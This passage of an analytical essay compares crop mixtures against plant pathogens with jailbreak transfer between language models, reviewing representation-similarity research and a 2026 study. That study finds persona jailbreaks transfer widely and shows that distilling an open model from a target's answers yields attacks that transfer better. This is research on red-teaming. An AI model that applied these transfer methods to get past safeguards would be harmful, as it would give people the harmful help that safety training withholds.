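The largest synthesis, *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, covers far more than cereals. Gibson and Nguyen (2020) drew 2,004 effect sizes, or estimates of how diversity affected parasitism, from 102 studies. They counted disease-causing microbes as parasites. For experiments, they divided the level of parasitism in diverse populations by the level in uniform ones, so a ratio of 0.5 means the diverse populations had half as much. For natural populations, they calculated the correlation between diversity and parasitism.

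| Kind of study | Number of studies | Average result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | Ratio of 0.493 | 0.416 to 0.579 |
| Experiments on other hosts | 24 | Ratio of 0.822 | 0.685 to 0.987 |
| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | Correlation of −0.029 | −0.210 to 0.154 |

Genetic diversity cut parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other experimental hosts, but had no consistent relationship with parasitism in natural populations. The crop figure is an average across 235 experiments. Counting each study once instead gives a reduction of about 42%.

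In 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers already knew how well the varieties they mixed resisted the disease. In 22 of 25 studies on other hosts, researchers combined genetic types without knowing this. Gibson and Nguyen consider the crop result a best case, in which genetic diversity translates directly into diversity in resistance. The studies on other hosts are probably the better comparison for language models, because nobody can yet choose models based on the internal features that make them vulnerable to a given jailbreak.

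Some natural populations had strong negative correlations between host diversity and parasitism, and others had strong positive ones. Gibson and Nguyen argue that the same protective effect can produce both. In an experiment, the researcher sets the hosts' diversity and then observes the disease, but in the wild, disease also changes the hosts over many generations. A parasite that does best on the most common type of host makes that type rarer, which favors the less common types and keeps the population diverse. The places with the most parasites may then have the most diverse hosts, even though diversity protects hosts. Two of the strongest positive correlations came from freshwater snails and their parasitic flatworms, and there is independent evidence of this kind of selection in such snails.

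A negative correlation is more likely where something other than disease determines host diversity, such as on an island, where the population may descend from a few founders. The correlation was −0.457 across island populations and −0.535 for threatened species, though the data included only three such species.

This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because researchers have rarely studied the same host and parasite both in experiments and in the wild. When Gibson and Nguyen compared both kinds of study on one scale, the difference between natural populations and experiments on non-crop hosts was small enough to be due to chance. A survey of commercial chatbots would also be hard to interpret if their developers had already retrained them against the attacks that worked best.

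### Specialists and generalists

Mixing hosts can help only if a pathogen infects some of them and not others, which biologists call specificity of infection. *A Conceptual Disease Cycle Model* (Paplauskas, 2025) describes two standard models of it. In the matching-alleles model, specificity is high. A parasite can infect a host only if their genes match, so a parasite that infects one type of host fails on others. In the gene-for-gene model, specificity is lower. One parasite can infect several types of host, and one host can resist several types of parasite. A parasite may also have a version of a gene that lets it infect every host.

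The difference is easy to see with the earlier value of four new infections in a uniform susceptible population. Suppose that several types of host are equally common and thoroughly mixed:

| Number of host types | New infections if the parasite infects one type | New infections if it infects every type |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1 | 4 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 4 |

Adding host types reduces the number of plants a specialist pathogen can infect, but a generalist can still infect them all. Mixing corn plants with the two cytoplasms would have slowed race T of the corn blight fungus but not race O, which attacked both types about equally.

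Jailbreaks could be specialists or generalists. One that exploits something every model has, or a gap every developer has left, would be a generalist and should work even on very different models.

Some evidence suggests that diversity protects animals and bacteria mainly against specialist parasites. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalyzed 211 effect sizes from 48 studies, taken from Gibson and Nguyen's collection and an earlier one. On average, parasites did 0.29 standard deviations worse in diverse populations than in uniform ones, a small benefit with a 95% confidence interval of 0.02 to 0.57.

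For parasites that infect only one host species, the reduction was 0.54 standard deviations when the parasites were genetically uniform and 0.76 when they were diverse. For parasites that infect several host species, the corresponding reductions were 0.42 and 0.23, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. Both estimates are still reductions, so the results do not show that host diversity is useless against these parasites.

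Paplauskas also had no direct data on specificity for most parasites, so the comparison uses the number of host species instead. But a parasite of a single species might infect every genetic type within it. The estimate for uniform specialist parasites depends heavily on one study of bacteria, which supplied 49 of the 68 effect sizes.

### Average losses and rare disasters

People fear uniform crops mainly because of rare disasters, and lowering the average amount of disease does not by itmake disasters less likely. Suppose a single strain can infect half of all host types. Each uniform population is then either fully susceptible or fully resistant, so some suffer badly while others escape. Mixed populations all contain some susceptible hosts and should have more similar amounts of disease. Even if the average were the same, the worst losses would be in uniform populations.

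Across all 211 comparisons, Paplauskas found no overall effect of host diversity on how much disease varied relative to its average. This variability was about 2% higher in diverse populations, with a confidence interval from 26% lower to 42% higher. Among specialist parasites, host diversity tended to reduce variability when the parasites were uniform and to increase it when they were diverse. Neither result was significant alone, but the difference between them was. However, 88 of the 89 effect sizes for uniform parasites came from laboratories, while 76% of those for diverse parasites came from the field, so the setting could explain the difference. The evidence that diversity lowers average disease is therefore stronger than the evidence that it makes outbreaks more predictable.

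### Two wheat diseases in the same field

A field experiment in Kansas offers a more direct comparison of pathogens. Cox, Garrett and colleagues (2004), in *Cultivar Mixtures for the Simultaneous Management of Multiple Diseases*, mixed two wheat varieties. One was susceptible to leaf rust, whose fungus is highly specialized, and the other to tan spot, whose fungus also infects barley, oats, rye and wild grasses. The researchers varied the proportions and measured each disease on the variety susceptible to it. These were the average reductions in 2001, compared with that variety grown alone:

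| Share of plants susceptible to the disease | Reduction in leaf rust | Reduction in tan spot |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 14% | 7% |
| 50% | 42% | 17% |
| 25% | 57% | 37% |

Over two years at two sites, the mixtures worked significantly better against leaf rust in three of the four trials. We would expect this from greater specificity, but leaf rust also spreads farther on the wind and goes through more generations in a season, and either difference could make a mixture more effective. The experiment cannot separate these possible causes.

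Mixtures could also favor pathogens that infect more types of host. A strain that can infect every variety in a field has more plants available than a strain restricted to one. Mundt writes that such strains have not taken over quickly in the few field observations available, but that neither mathematical models nor experiments have settled the question. In most models, a strain able to overcome many resistance genes reproduces less well as a result, but Mundt doubts that this is consistently true in agriculture. Without this disadvantage or some other check, generalist strains would spread and the mixture would gradually lose its effect.

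## What it means for two models to share representations

Mixing crop varieties helps only when the varieties differ in something the pathogen depends on. The comparison with jailbreaks assumes that models from different makers have learned similar representations, and so do not differ much in what a jailbreak depends on. Researchers measure this similarity in several ways, and the results depend heavily on the method.

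### Counting shared neighbors

To compute the nearest-neighbor measure, a researcher gives the same prompts to both models and records each model's representation of every prompt at a chosen layer. For each prompt, the researcher lists the *k* other prompts with the closest representations in one model, then does the same for the other model. Each entry in a list counts as a link from one prompt to another. The score is

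*m* = (links present in both models) / (links present in at least one)

Suppose *k* is 3, and a prompt's nearest neighbors are A, B and C in one model and B, C and D in the other. The models share two of the four neighbors, so the score for this prompt is 2/4, or 0.5.

Angell and colleagues used this version on 10,000 ordinary instructions with *k* = 100. If two models had nothing in common, each prompt on one model's list would have about a 1% chance of being on the other's. The two lists would share about one of their 199 distinct prompts, for a score of about 0.005. Some researchers instead divide the number of shared neighbors by *k*, which gives 2/3 in the small example and a chance level of 0.01 in the large one. If two models share a fraction *s* of their neighbors, dividing by *k* gives *s*, while the version Angell and colleagues used gives *s*/(2 − *s*), so a score is hard to interpret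 without knowing which method produced it.

The measure ignores rotation and overall scale. Suppose model A represents prompts P and Q as the points (3, 1) and (3, 2), while model B represents them as (−1, 3) and (−2, 3). B's points are A's points rotated a quarter turn around the origin, so P and Q are a distance of 1 apart in both models. If the same rotation holds for every other prompt, all the lists of neighbors match and the score is 1. Doubling all of B's numbers would not change the score. But adding (0, 1) to P's representation in model A produces Q's, while adding it in model B gives (−1, 4) instead of Q's (−2, 3).

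A high score therefore can't show that a change to one model's activations would have the same effect in another. The score also leaves out exact distances and the order of neighbors within each list. Angell and colleagues used harmless prompts to keep refusal from affecting the result, so their scores do not directly show whether two models represent harmful requests alike.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

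Angell and colleagues took the idea of comparing neighbors from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024), the best-known argument that models are becoming more alike. The hypothesis is that neural networks are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality", even when they learn from different data, with different objectives, or from images instead of text. It is named after Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real objects. In the analogy, text and images are the shadows, and a model that learns enough about either should recover the structure of the world that produced them.

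Huh and colleagues propose three reasons why models come to share representations. Fewer representations work well for many tasks than for one, so training on more tasks leaves models with fewer options. Larger models are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Neural networks also tend toward simple solutions, which should keep large models from settling on different, needlessly complicated ones.

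They also prove that convergence happens in an idealized world. In it, a model learns to distinguish things that occur close together from things paired at random. Under certain conditions, the best representation *f* satisfies

⟨*f*(*a*), *f*(*b*)⟩ = log [*P*(*a*, *b*) / (*P*(*a*)*P*(*b*))] + a constant

The left side is the inner product of two representations, a measure of how similar they are. The right side measures how much more often *a* and *b* occur together than they would by chance. If text and images both recorded every event without losing information, the right side would be the same for both, and a text model and an image model would learn the same geometry. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the proof does not strictly cover such cases.

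Huh and colleagues first compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on more tasks also represented images more similarly. They then compared language models with vision models, using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors for the captions matched a vision model's neighbors for the images. But the best score was only 0.16, which means that the models shared an average of 1.6 of their ten nearest neighbors, compared with 0.1 by chance. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference.

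### Agreement up to a rotation

Image models are a severe test of the hypothesis, but jailbreak transfer mostly concerns pairs of language models, for which the evidence is stronger. The newest evidence comes from *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (November 2026), in which Murphy and Brostow examine whether models have similar internal directions for making particular words more likely.

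To find the direction for a word, the researchers measured how small changes at one layer affect the model's final layer, averaged over many passages of text. If the matrix *J* describes that average effect and *u* is the vector that the model uses to score the word at the end, the direction is

*v* = *J*ᵀ*u*

Adding *v* to the activations makes the word more likely and also affects other words. For example, pushing a model toward "dog" should also make "puppy" more likely.

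Murphy and Brostow first compared how 23 base models from five families arrange these directions. Across 207 pairs from different families, agreement rose from 0.50 at the first layer to 0.78 in late layers, on a scale where 1 means the same geometry. Shuffling the words reduced it to 0.002. Agreement was still 0.57 after they replaced the intermediate layers with random ones, so some of it does not depend on what those layers have learned.

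They then tested whether a rotation could carry directions from one model to another. For 56 pairs of models from different families, counting A to B and B to A separately, they fitted a rotation on 6,000 words. They applied it to the first model's directions for 300 other words and added the results to the second model's activations. The side effects on 2,499 words correlated with those of the second model's own directions at 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in late ones. The best linear map, which can also stretch and shear, reached 0.85 and 0.78, so the rotation's correlations were about 92% as high.

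Comparing angles makes sense only if the angles within each model mean something. A network could in principle stretch its activations along one axis and have the next layer undo the stretching, with no effect on its output. The language models in this study rescale their activations to a standard size before each layer processes them, which rules this out and gives the angles a definite meaning. The rescaling doesn't explain why separately trained models should have similar angles. Murphy and Brostow suggest that the Platonic hypothesis might explain it, but leave the idea for others to test.

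Their result is strong evidence that language models from different developers organize common words similarly. It is weaker evidence about jailbreaks, because the main tests used single words and base models, which had not had safety training.

### How the choice of measure changes the answer

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) mainly objects that some measures give large models high scores even when the models have nothing in common. One cause is that measures that compare the whole geometry can find accidental agreement when the representations have many dimensions and the researcher uses few inputs. The other is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of another and report the best match, so models with more layers have more chances for a high score. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 give 768 chances.

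Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the inputs so that the two models' representations no longer corresponded, then repeating the whole analysis, including the search for the best layers. They counted as evidence only the part of a score above what shuffling produced. On the original comparison of text with images, the correlation between a language model's ability and a standard measure of global similarity fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbor measure stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which inputs are neighbors but not on the distances between them, and say that this refines the Platonic hypothesis rather than refuting it.

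Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) are more skeptical in *Back into Plato's Cave*. In a collection of only 1,024 inputs, an image's nearest neighbor may not be very similar to it. When they increased the collection to 15 million and still compared the 10 nearest neighbors, the share common to a language model and a vision model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Agreement remained stable when they instead let the number of neighbors grow to 1% of the collection, which suggests that the models share broad categories but not finer distinctions. Newer language models also did not continue the trend toward closer agreement with vision models on tests of reasoning and knowledge.

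This criticism applies much less to pairs of language models. Pairs of models that handle the same kind of data kept scores between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections. But one of these pairs was two sizes of the same language model, so it provides little evidence about models from different makers. Koepke and colleagues also compared six language models from different families on long descriptions of images, and the models' distances correlated at 0.94 to 0.98 even among images of the same category.

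*Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (Wu and Khosla, 2026) reports much lower agreement. Across 16 models, the correlation between distances was about 0.53 over all pairs of sentences from the web, but only about 0.10 among the closest pairs. Part of that drop may come from using correlations, since small errors matter more when all the distances are nearly equal. The 16 models also included older ones and ones that read a whole sentence at once instead of predicting the next word. Still, the gap between 0.10 and 0.98 shows that "similar representations" means little unless the models, the texts and the measure are specified.

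The size of the neighborhood matters for the jailbreak studies. Angell and colleagues used 100 neighbors out of 10,000 prompts, or 1%, the same proportion at which Koepke and colleagues found mainly broad agreement between text and images. A high score at that proportion might mean that two models group recipes with recipes and programming questions with programming questions. Safety training often requires a model to make finer distinctions, between a harmful request and a harmless one on the same subject.

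Similarity also depends on the layer. *A theory of platonic representations in language models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) explains why translated sentences are most similar in the middle layers. Early layers process the particular words of a language and late layers prepare to produce them, while the middle layers represent more of the meaning. Angell and colleagues took representations from four-fifths of the way through each model because that depth best predicted transfer. This is a reasonable way to search for a useful layer, but it could make the relationship between similarity and transfer look stronger than it would at a depth chosen in advance.

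### Unusual prompts

Most similarity scores come from ordinary text, but many jailbreaks use unusual text, such as rare languages, encodings or strings of meaningless characters. Wu and Khosla found that agreement between models falls as text becomes less natural. It was about 0.48 for sentences with one made-up word, 0.34 when made-up words replaced all the content words, and 0.31 for lists of made-up words, so the models still have something in common even on meaningless text.

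Models also agree less about rare words than common ones, as Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) found in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. They attribute this to noise, because a model sees few examples of a rare word and estimates its representation less precisely. Their data suggest that the noise shrinks with the square root of the word's frequency, as sampling error in a poll shrinks with the square root of the sample size. If the same holds for whole prompts, similarity scores measured on everyday instructions would overstate how similarly two models represent unusual ones.

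Their theory also offers a reply to critics of global similarity. It treats a representation as a sum of directions for attributes, such as "animal" or "red", plus noise. Two models might represent the same attributes but weight them differently. The distances between things would then differ from one model to the other, but things that share many attributes would still be neighbors in both. As evidence, Bangachev and colleagues used a separate program to break each representation into a small number of active features, and often found more agreement between those features than between the original representations.

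*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that correlations alone can't settle what a representation is about. Suppose a group of activations responds to dangerous requests. These activations might track the danger itself, or words that usually occur in dangerous requests. The danger and the words occur together in ordinary prompts, so a similarity score computed on those prompts could not distinguish a model that tracks the danger from one that tracks the words. A jailbreak that avoids the usual words would distinguish them, because only the activations that track danger would respond to it.

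### Shared training data as the cause

Models could also be similar because their makers trained them on the same text. Many use parts of Common Crawl, a huge public collection of web pages, as well as Wikipedia and books. In plant terms, the resemblance might come from common ancestry rather than from unrelated lines becoming alike.

Li, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*, trained pairs of small models and varied how much data the two models shared. The models' representations generally became more similar as the overlap increased, for both language and image models. In another experiment, the researchers trained both models in a pair on the same images of colored shapes and digits, but varied what the models had to identify. The more the two tasks had in common, the more similar the representations became. Because the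 models were small and both members of each pair had the same design, the size of these effects in commercial models is unknown.

The ideal test needs models trained on fully independent data, which *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* (2026) acknowledges is unattainable for large models. The paper still argues for shared structure, because image and text models have structure in common even though their training data overlap very little. This support is limited, however, because Koepke and colleagues found that agreement between images and text was the least detailed.

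Models trained on different languages provide a better test. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) compared three models of the same design, trained separately on English, Chinese and French. The researchers fitted a rotation between each pair of models on 825 sentences and found that it also worked on held-out sentences. The models therefore had similar geometry without being trained on the same sentences, though texts in different languages cover many of the same subjects.

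Doshi and colleagues removed that remaining overlap by inventing languages. Each language had a four-level grammar, and two languages could share upper-level rules but differ in their lower-level rules and symbols. Separate models trained on the two languages developed similar geometry in their middle layers, and the similarity increased with the number of shared levels. Models can therefore become alike without sharing any training text, if the same hidden structure produced the texts. Researchers have not settled how much of the similarity between real models comes from such structure and how much comes from copies of the same web pages.

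For today's chatbots, the reason models share representations makes little practical difference, since a weakness that came from common training data is still shared. The reason matters a great deal for predicting what would happen if developers trained models on different data. Different data should make models less alike if overlapping training data is the main cause, but would have much less effect if the main cause is the structure of the world.

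### Geometry, coordinates and behavior

When researchers write that two models share representations, they may mean that the models have similar geometry, identical coordinates or similar behavior. Two models can have any one of these without the others.

Two models have similar geometry if they place the same inputs close together, as models A and B did with P and Q. They have identical coordinates if the same numbers stand for the same thing in both. Doshi and colleagues call these "similarity" and "alignment", and found that even a single model can have similarity without alignment between its representations of two languages. A model trained on two invented languages represented translated sentences with similar geometry, but it used the same coordinates for both languages only when its training data contained enough sentences that mixed them.

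Models trained separately are even less likely to use the same coordinates, because rotating a network's internal coordinates need not change its output. Murphy and Brostow needed thousands of matched words and access to both models' internals to find the rotation between them. In the earlier example, the quarter turn changes A's direction (0, 1) into (−1, 0), and adding that to P in model B does produce Q. Without the rotation, similar geometry does not help move a direction from one model to the other.

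Two models behave similarly when they give similar outputs for the same inputs. *What if I ask in alia lingua?* (2025) calls this functional similarity and argues that it better reflects what users experience. Suppose Q is a harmful request and P is a harmless one in similar words. Model A might refuse only Q while model B refuses both, because their makers set different thresholds for refusal, yet the models' nearest-neighbor score would still be 1.

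*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) proves that representational similarity guarantees functional similarity on every task. It defines representational similarity much more strictly than having the same neighbors, because the representations must preserve the same information about the whole input. The guarantee also concerns what someone could work out from the representations, which may differ from what the model does with them. For example, two models might both contain enough information to recognize a harmful request, but only one might refuse it.

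Murphy and Brostow found a gap of this kind between two models that had arranged their directions in much the same way. When they pushed both models toward the same word, using each model's own direction, the side effects on other words correlated only moderately, at 0.44 to 0.45.

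## Whether similar models fall to the same jailbreaks

The most direct test of whether models with similar representations share weaknesses is a study by Angell and colleagues, presented at a machine learning conference in 2026. They tried the same jailbreaks on 20 models and checked whether the jailbreaks transferred better between more similar models. They then trained some models to be more alike to see whether transfer increased.

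### Twenty models and 10,329 prompts

The study used seven Llama models from Meta, seven Gemma models from Google and six Qwen models from Alibaba, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. All had gone through safety training. Anyone can download these models, so the researchers could record their internal activations, which the makers of commercial chatbots keep private.

The jailbreaks came from StrongREJECT, a public benchmark that applies 33 jailbreak methods to 313 harmful requests, producing 10,329 prompts. The researchers collected ten responses to each prompt from each model, about two million in all. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, compared each response with the original request and scored it from 0, for a safe or irrelevant answer, to 1, for a fully harmful and helpful one. A response that didn't refuse but contained nothing useful should score low, which avoids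 the main error of keyword matching.

Angell and colleagues defined a jailbreak's strength on a model as the average of its ten scores, and its success as the highest. If a model refuses eight times and complies fully twice, the jailbreak has a strength of 0.2 and a success of 1. They measured strength on the source model and success on the target, where they counted a jailbreak as successful if its highest score was at least 0.5.

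This standard for the target is lenient, because a jailbreak that works on one try in ten has about a 65% chance of working at least once in ten tries. But a single try would have been unreliable, because responses to the same prompt vary so much. For nearly one prompt in five, the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1.

In a February 2026 talk, Angell said that ten responses per prompt were "nowhere near enough" and described later work that used 10,000. Some harmful responses appeared only about once in 1,000 or 5,000 tries. Ten tries would catch a one-in-1,000 response only about 1% of the time, so some jailbreaks that the study counted as failing on a target would eventually have worked.

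### What the transfer score measures

Angell and colleagues scored transfer between two models with a standard statistic called AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here it measures how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts whether it succeeds on the target model. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that succeeds on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

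Suppose there are only six jailbreaks:

| Jailbreak | Strength on the source | Result on the target |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | Succeeds |
| B | 0.7 | Fails |
| C | 0.6 | Succeeds |
| D | 0.3 | Fails |
| E | 0.2 | Fails |
| F | 0.1 | Fails |

Comparing each of the two successes, A and C, with each of the four failures gives eight pairs. A was stronger on the source model than all four failures, and C was stronger than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875.

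AUROC can be high even when few jailbreaks transfer. Suppose 200 of 1,000 jailbreaks are strong on the source, but only the ten strongest work on the target. AUROC is 1, because every success was stronger on the source than every failure, yet only 5% of the strong jailbreaks transferred. AUROC can also be low when nearly all jailbreaks transfer. If 90% of jailbreaks work on a poorly defended target, regardless of their strength on the source, AUROC is 0.5. This matters for interpreting the study because Angell told the audience that success rates on these models were "actually pretty low".

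Unlike the transfer rate, AUROC does not rise just because a target is weak in general. In the earlier example of 400 attacks on models A and B, the transfer rate was 30% whether B was weak in general or shared A's weakness. If we measure each attack's strength by whether it succeeded on A, AUROC is about 0.53 when B is weak in general and 0.87 when B shares A's weakness.

The other problem in that example is that some attacks may be strong against every model, and AUROC does not solve it. Such attacks would raise AUROC for all pairs, similar or not, so the evidence for shared weaknesses has to come from the difference in AUROC between similar and dissimilar pairs.

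### Similar pairs always shared weaknesses

The 20 models make 190 pairs. For each pair, Angell and colleagues averaged AUROC over both directions (A to B and B to A), then compared that average with the pair's nearest-neighbor similarity.

In this sample, jailbreaks transferred strongly between all the highly similar pairs of models. They also transferred strongly between some dissimilar pairs, which is why Angell described the overall correlation as loose.

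Strong transfer between dissimilar models could have several causes. Some jailbreaks may work on almost any model. Two models may share one decisive weakness despite being different overall, like unrelated corn lines with the Texas cytoplasm. Two small models may also fail to understand the same prompts, because some jailbreaks disguise the request so heavily that a less capable model can't work out what it is being asked and gives a useless answer. Those prompts will be weak on one model and unsuccessful on the other, which raises AUROC even if the models' safety training has no common flaw.

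The opposite also happened in corn, where nearly identical plants differed in susceptibility because only one had *T-urf13*. The study found no such pair of models, but its sample made one unlikely. An audience member at the talk pointed out that a Llama model before and after refusal training would have almost the same representations of ordinary text but respond completely differently to harmful requests. Angell agreed that such a counterexample was possible, but the study couldn't have included this one because all 20 of its models had already learned to refuse.

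Similarity and transfer were much more closely correlated among models with at least 14 billion parameters. Angell noted that this agrees with the Platonic representation hypothesis, in which larger models converge. But only six models were that large: three 70-billion-parameter Llamas, one Gemma and two Qwens. They make 15 pairs, four of them within a family. If those four pairs had both the highest similarity and the strongest transfer, they could produce much of the upward trend even if similarity barely predicted transfer among the other eleven.

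The same problem affects the full sample, in which 57 of the 190 pairs are within a family. Pairs from different families were less similar, as Angell expected, because members of a family may share training data or learn from one another's outputs. They probably also share much of their safety training. If a company reused its safety data, its models would have the same gaps, and they would also have similar representations for unrelated reasons. Testing only the 133 pairs from different families would be cleaner, and other researchers could do this because Angell has made the code and data public.

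### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues tried to avoid these problems by changing how similar two models were and measuring how transfer changed. They used distillation, which means training one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. They then tested whether jailbreaks from the student worked on the teacher. An attacker could realistically do the same by training an open model on a commercial chatbot's answers and developing attacks on the open model.

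Each teacher answered 52,000 harmless instructions, and the student trained on the answers. The researchers mixed in 5,120 of the student's own refusals of harmful requests. According to Angell, training without these refusals completely destroyed the student's safety training. The student never saw how the teacher responded to a harmful request or a jailbreak.

| Teacher (target) | Student (source) | Change in similarity |
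|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2 27B | Qwen-2.5 14B | From 0.28 to 0.42 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Qwen-2.5 7B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | Llama-3.2 3B | Up by 0.10 to 0.12 |

For Gemma and Qwen, similarity rose from 0.28 to 0.42, or from roughly 44 shared neighbors in 100 to 59. This is a large change, because similarity above 0.5, or about 67 shared neighbors, was rare among the original 20 models.

As a control, the researchers also distilled within a family, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama into a 3-billion-parameter one. Similarity barely changed. The researchers suggest that the smaller model's capacity limits how similar it can become, and that models in a family may already have learned from the same data or from one another. Training on another model's answers therefore doesn't always raise the similarity score. It would be even more useful to know whether jailbreak transfer rose in this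 pair, because a rise without a matching rise in similarity would point to some other effect of distillation.

The size of the increase in the other pairs is also somewhat uncertain. The 10,000 instructions used to measure similarity came from the same dataset as the 52,000 used for distillation, so the student had already trained on the teacher's answers to them. New prompts might have shown a smaller increase.

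### How transfer changed

For this experiment, Angell and colleagues replaced AUROC with a measure closer to an ordinary transfer rate. They took all the jailbreaks above a strength threshold on the student and averaged their success scores on the teacher. Transfer rose in all three pairs at every threshold from 0.5 to 0.9. Angell called the gain "a little bit marginal" for the original set of jailbreaks but said it was larger for the largest pair.

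The jailbreaks and the teacher stayed the same during this test, so the same jailbreaks worked on the teacher at the end as at the start, apart from chance variation in its responses. Transfer rose because the set of jailbreaks that worked on the student changed. Suppose 100 jailbreaks are strong on the student at first, and 30 of them also work on the teacher. If the student learns to resist 40 of the others, 60 strong jailbreaks remain, and the transfer rate rises from 30% to 50% even though the teacher is no more vulnerable than before.

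One persona jailbreak, which asks the model to play a character without scruples, had a strength of almost 0.9 on the original Qwen-2.5 7B but was weak on Llama-3.1 8B. After Qwen was trained on Llama's harmless answers, it began to refuse this jailbreak too. Angell found this especially interesting because Qwen seemed to have acquired Llama's resistance without training on any of Llama's refusals, but warned against drawing strong conclusions from a single jailbreak.

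The result still supports the idea that similar models share weaknesses, since jailbreaks that worked on the student after distillation were more likely to work on the teacher. But it doesn't show that similarity exposed the teacher to more attacks. Transfer could also rise if distillation made the student harder to attack, so that the only jailbreaks that still worked on it were strong enough to work on almost any model.

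A second test avoids part of this problem. The researchers used an automated search to develop new attacks on each student, once before distillation and once after. The attacks developed after distillation always transferred better to the teachers. Angell described the improvement as marginal for the smallest pair, close to 50% in relative terms for a larger pair, and greater still for the largest. The attacks differed while the teachers stayed the same, so distillation did help produce attacks that worked better on the teachers.

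This is the study's best evidence that an attacker could benefit from making models more alike. It covers only three pairs, with one training run each, and one kind of automated attack, which adds a meaningless string of text to the request. Angell said that most current models resist this kind of attack.

### Whether similarity was the cause

Besides changing a student model's representations, distillation changes how the student writes, how readily it complies and how confident it is, and any of these could affect which jailbreaks work. Even training meant to make a model safer can backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* describes training three open models on the refusals that OpenAI's o1-mini gave to about 28,000 jailbreak prompts in many languages. All three became easier to jailbreak on a separate test, by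 up to 16.6 percentage points.

A student can also pick up traits that have no obvious connection to its training data. In the best-known example of this "subliminal learning", researchers told a model to love owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model trained on those numbers also came to prefer owls. Konig, Kazmi and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, apply the idea to safety by altering two teachers' behavior to varying degrees and training students only on the teachers' harmless outputs. Angell noted that the owl experiment closely resembles the jailbreak study. If a teacher's harmless answers carry traces of its general behavior, the student may acquire the teacher's weaknesses directly, and the rise in similarity may be only a side effect.

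Similarity jumped early in distillation and then leveled off, but transfer did not follow the same curve, so the timing of the changes doesn't settle the matter. Angell and colleagues suggest that the curves differ because they measured similarity at only one layer, while a model's response depends on all of them. They may well be right, but if so, the similarity they measured was at best a rough proxy for whatever made the attacks transfer.

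At the talk, someone asked whether the student's new resistance came from the teacher or was just a side effect of extra training. Angell replied that the evidence wasn't enough to tell. As a control, it could help to distill a third model into the student and measure transfer to the original target. If transfer rose as much as before without the student becoming more like the target, extra training would be the better explanation. If transfer rose only when the student became more like the target, similarity would be a much stronger candidate.

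Angell also defended measuring similarity with harmless prompts. The questioner who raised the case of Llama before and after refusal training thought that prompts near the boundary of refusal would be more relevant. Angell answered that ordinary prompts are a weaker test of what matters for jailbreaks, so a correlation found with them is a stronger result. This is a good reply to the worry that the researchers built refusal into their similarity measure, but it doesn't rule out a common cause, such as a company using the same data and safety training for several models.

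In one published version of the abstract, distillation "causally increases" transfer, while in the version in the publication record it "systematically increases" transfer. The second wording is more cautious and fits the evidence better, because the experiment shows that distillation can increase transfer but not that greater similarity caused the increase.

The study also doesn't rule out the rival explanation that safety training fails to cover unusual inputs. Angell and colleagues first argued that jailbreaks succeed because of a deeper flaw in how models represent text, not merely because safety training fails to generalize. In the talk, Angell put more weight on generalization, saying these vulnerabilities exploit "some sort of lack of generalization in the model". Both explanations can be true, because safety training might generalize similarly in models with similar representations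 and so leave the same gaps.

### Persona and cipher jailbreaks

The final version of *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* reports that persona jailbreaks transfer far more often than cipher jailbreaks. A persona jailbreak uses ordinary language to place the request in a fictional or seemingly legitimate setting. A cipher jailbreak disguises the text of the request. The researchers suggest that persona jailbreaks exploit representations that models have in common, while cipher jailbreaks depend on quirks of individual models.

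In plant terms, persona jailbreaks would be generalist pathogens. Angell said that cipher jailbreaks were less likely to transfer and also less successful in general, so they may be closer to weak pathogens, which do badly on nearly all hosts, than to specialists.

One type of jailbreak can transfer more often than another simply because it succeeds more often. Suppose persona jailbreaks work on each model 40% of the time and cipher jailbreaks 5% of the time, and success on one model is independent of success on another. Persona jailbreaks would then transfer 40% of the time and cipher jailbreaks 5%, an eightfold difference, even though the models have no weakness in common. To show that cipher jailbreaks are specialized to certain models, researchers would need to find ones that reliably work on some models and reliably fail on others that can read the ciphers.

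The generalist interpretation is also hard to reconcile with the study's main finding, because similarity cannot predict where a true generalist will work. Similarity should matter most for jailbreaks that work on some models but not others. A useful next step would be to compare transfer with similarity separately for each of the 33 methods.

The persona jailbreak that Qwen learned to resist shows why such a breakdown would help. Angell recalled that it worked extremely well on only three to six of the 20 models, including Qwen-2.5 7B and, apparently, all the Gemma 2 models, which come from a different company. It was much weaker on the rest. Persona jailbreaks may transfer widely as a group, but this one behaved more like race T of the corn blight fungus, which severely harmed some hosts and did little to others. In the notation used for corn, *U*(*p*) would be between 0.15 and 0.30.

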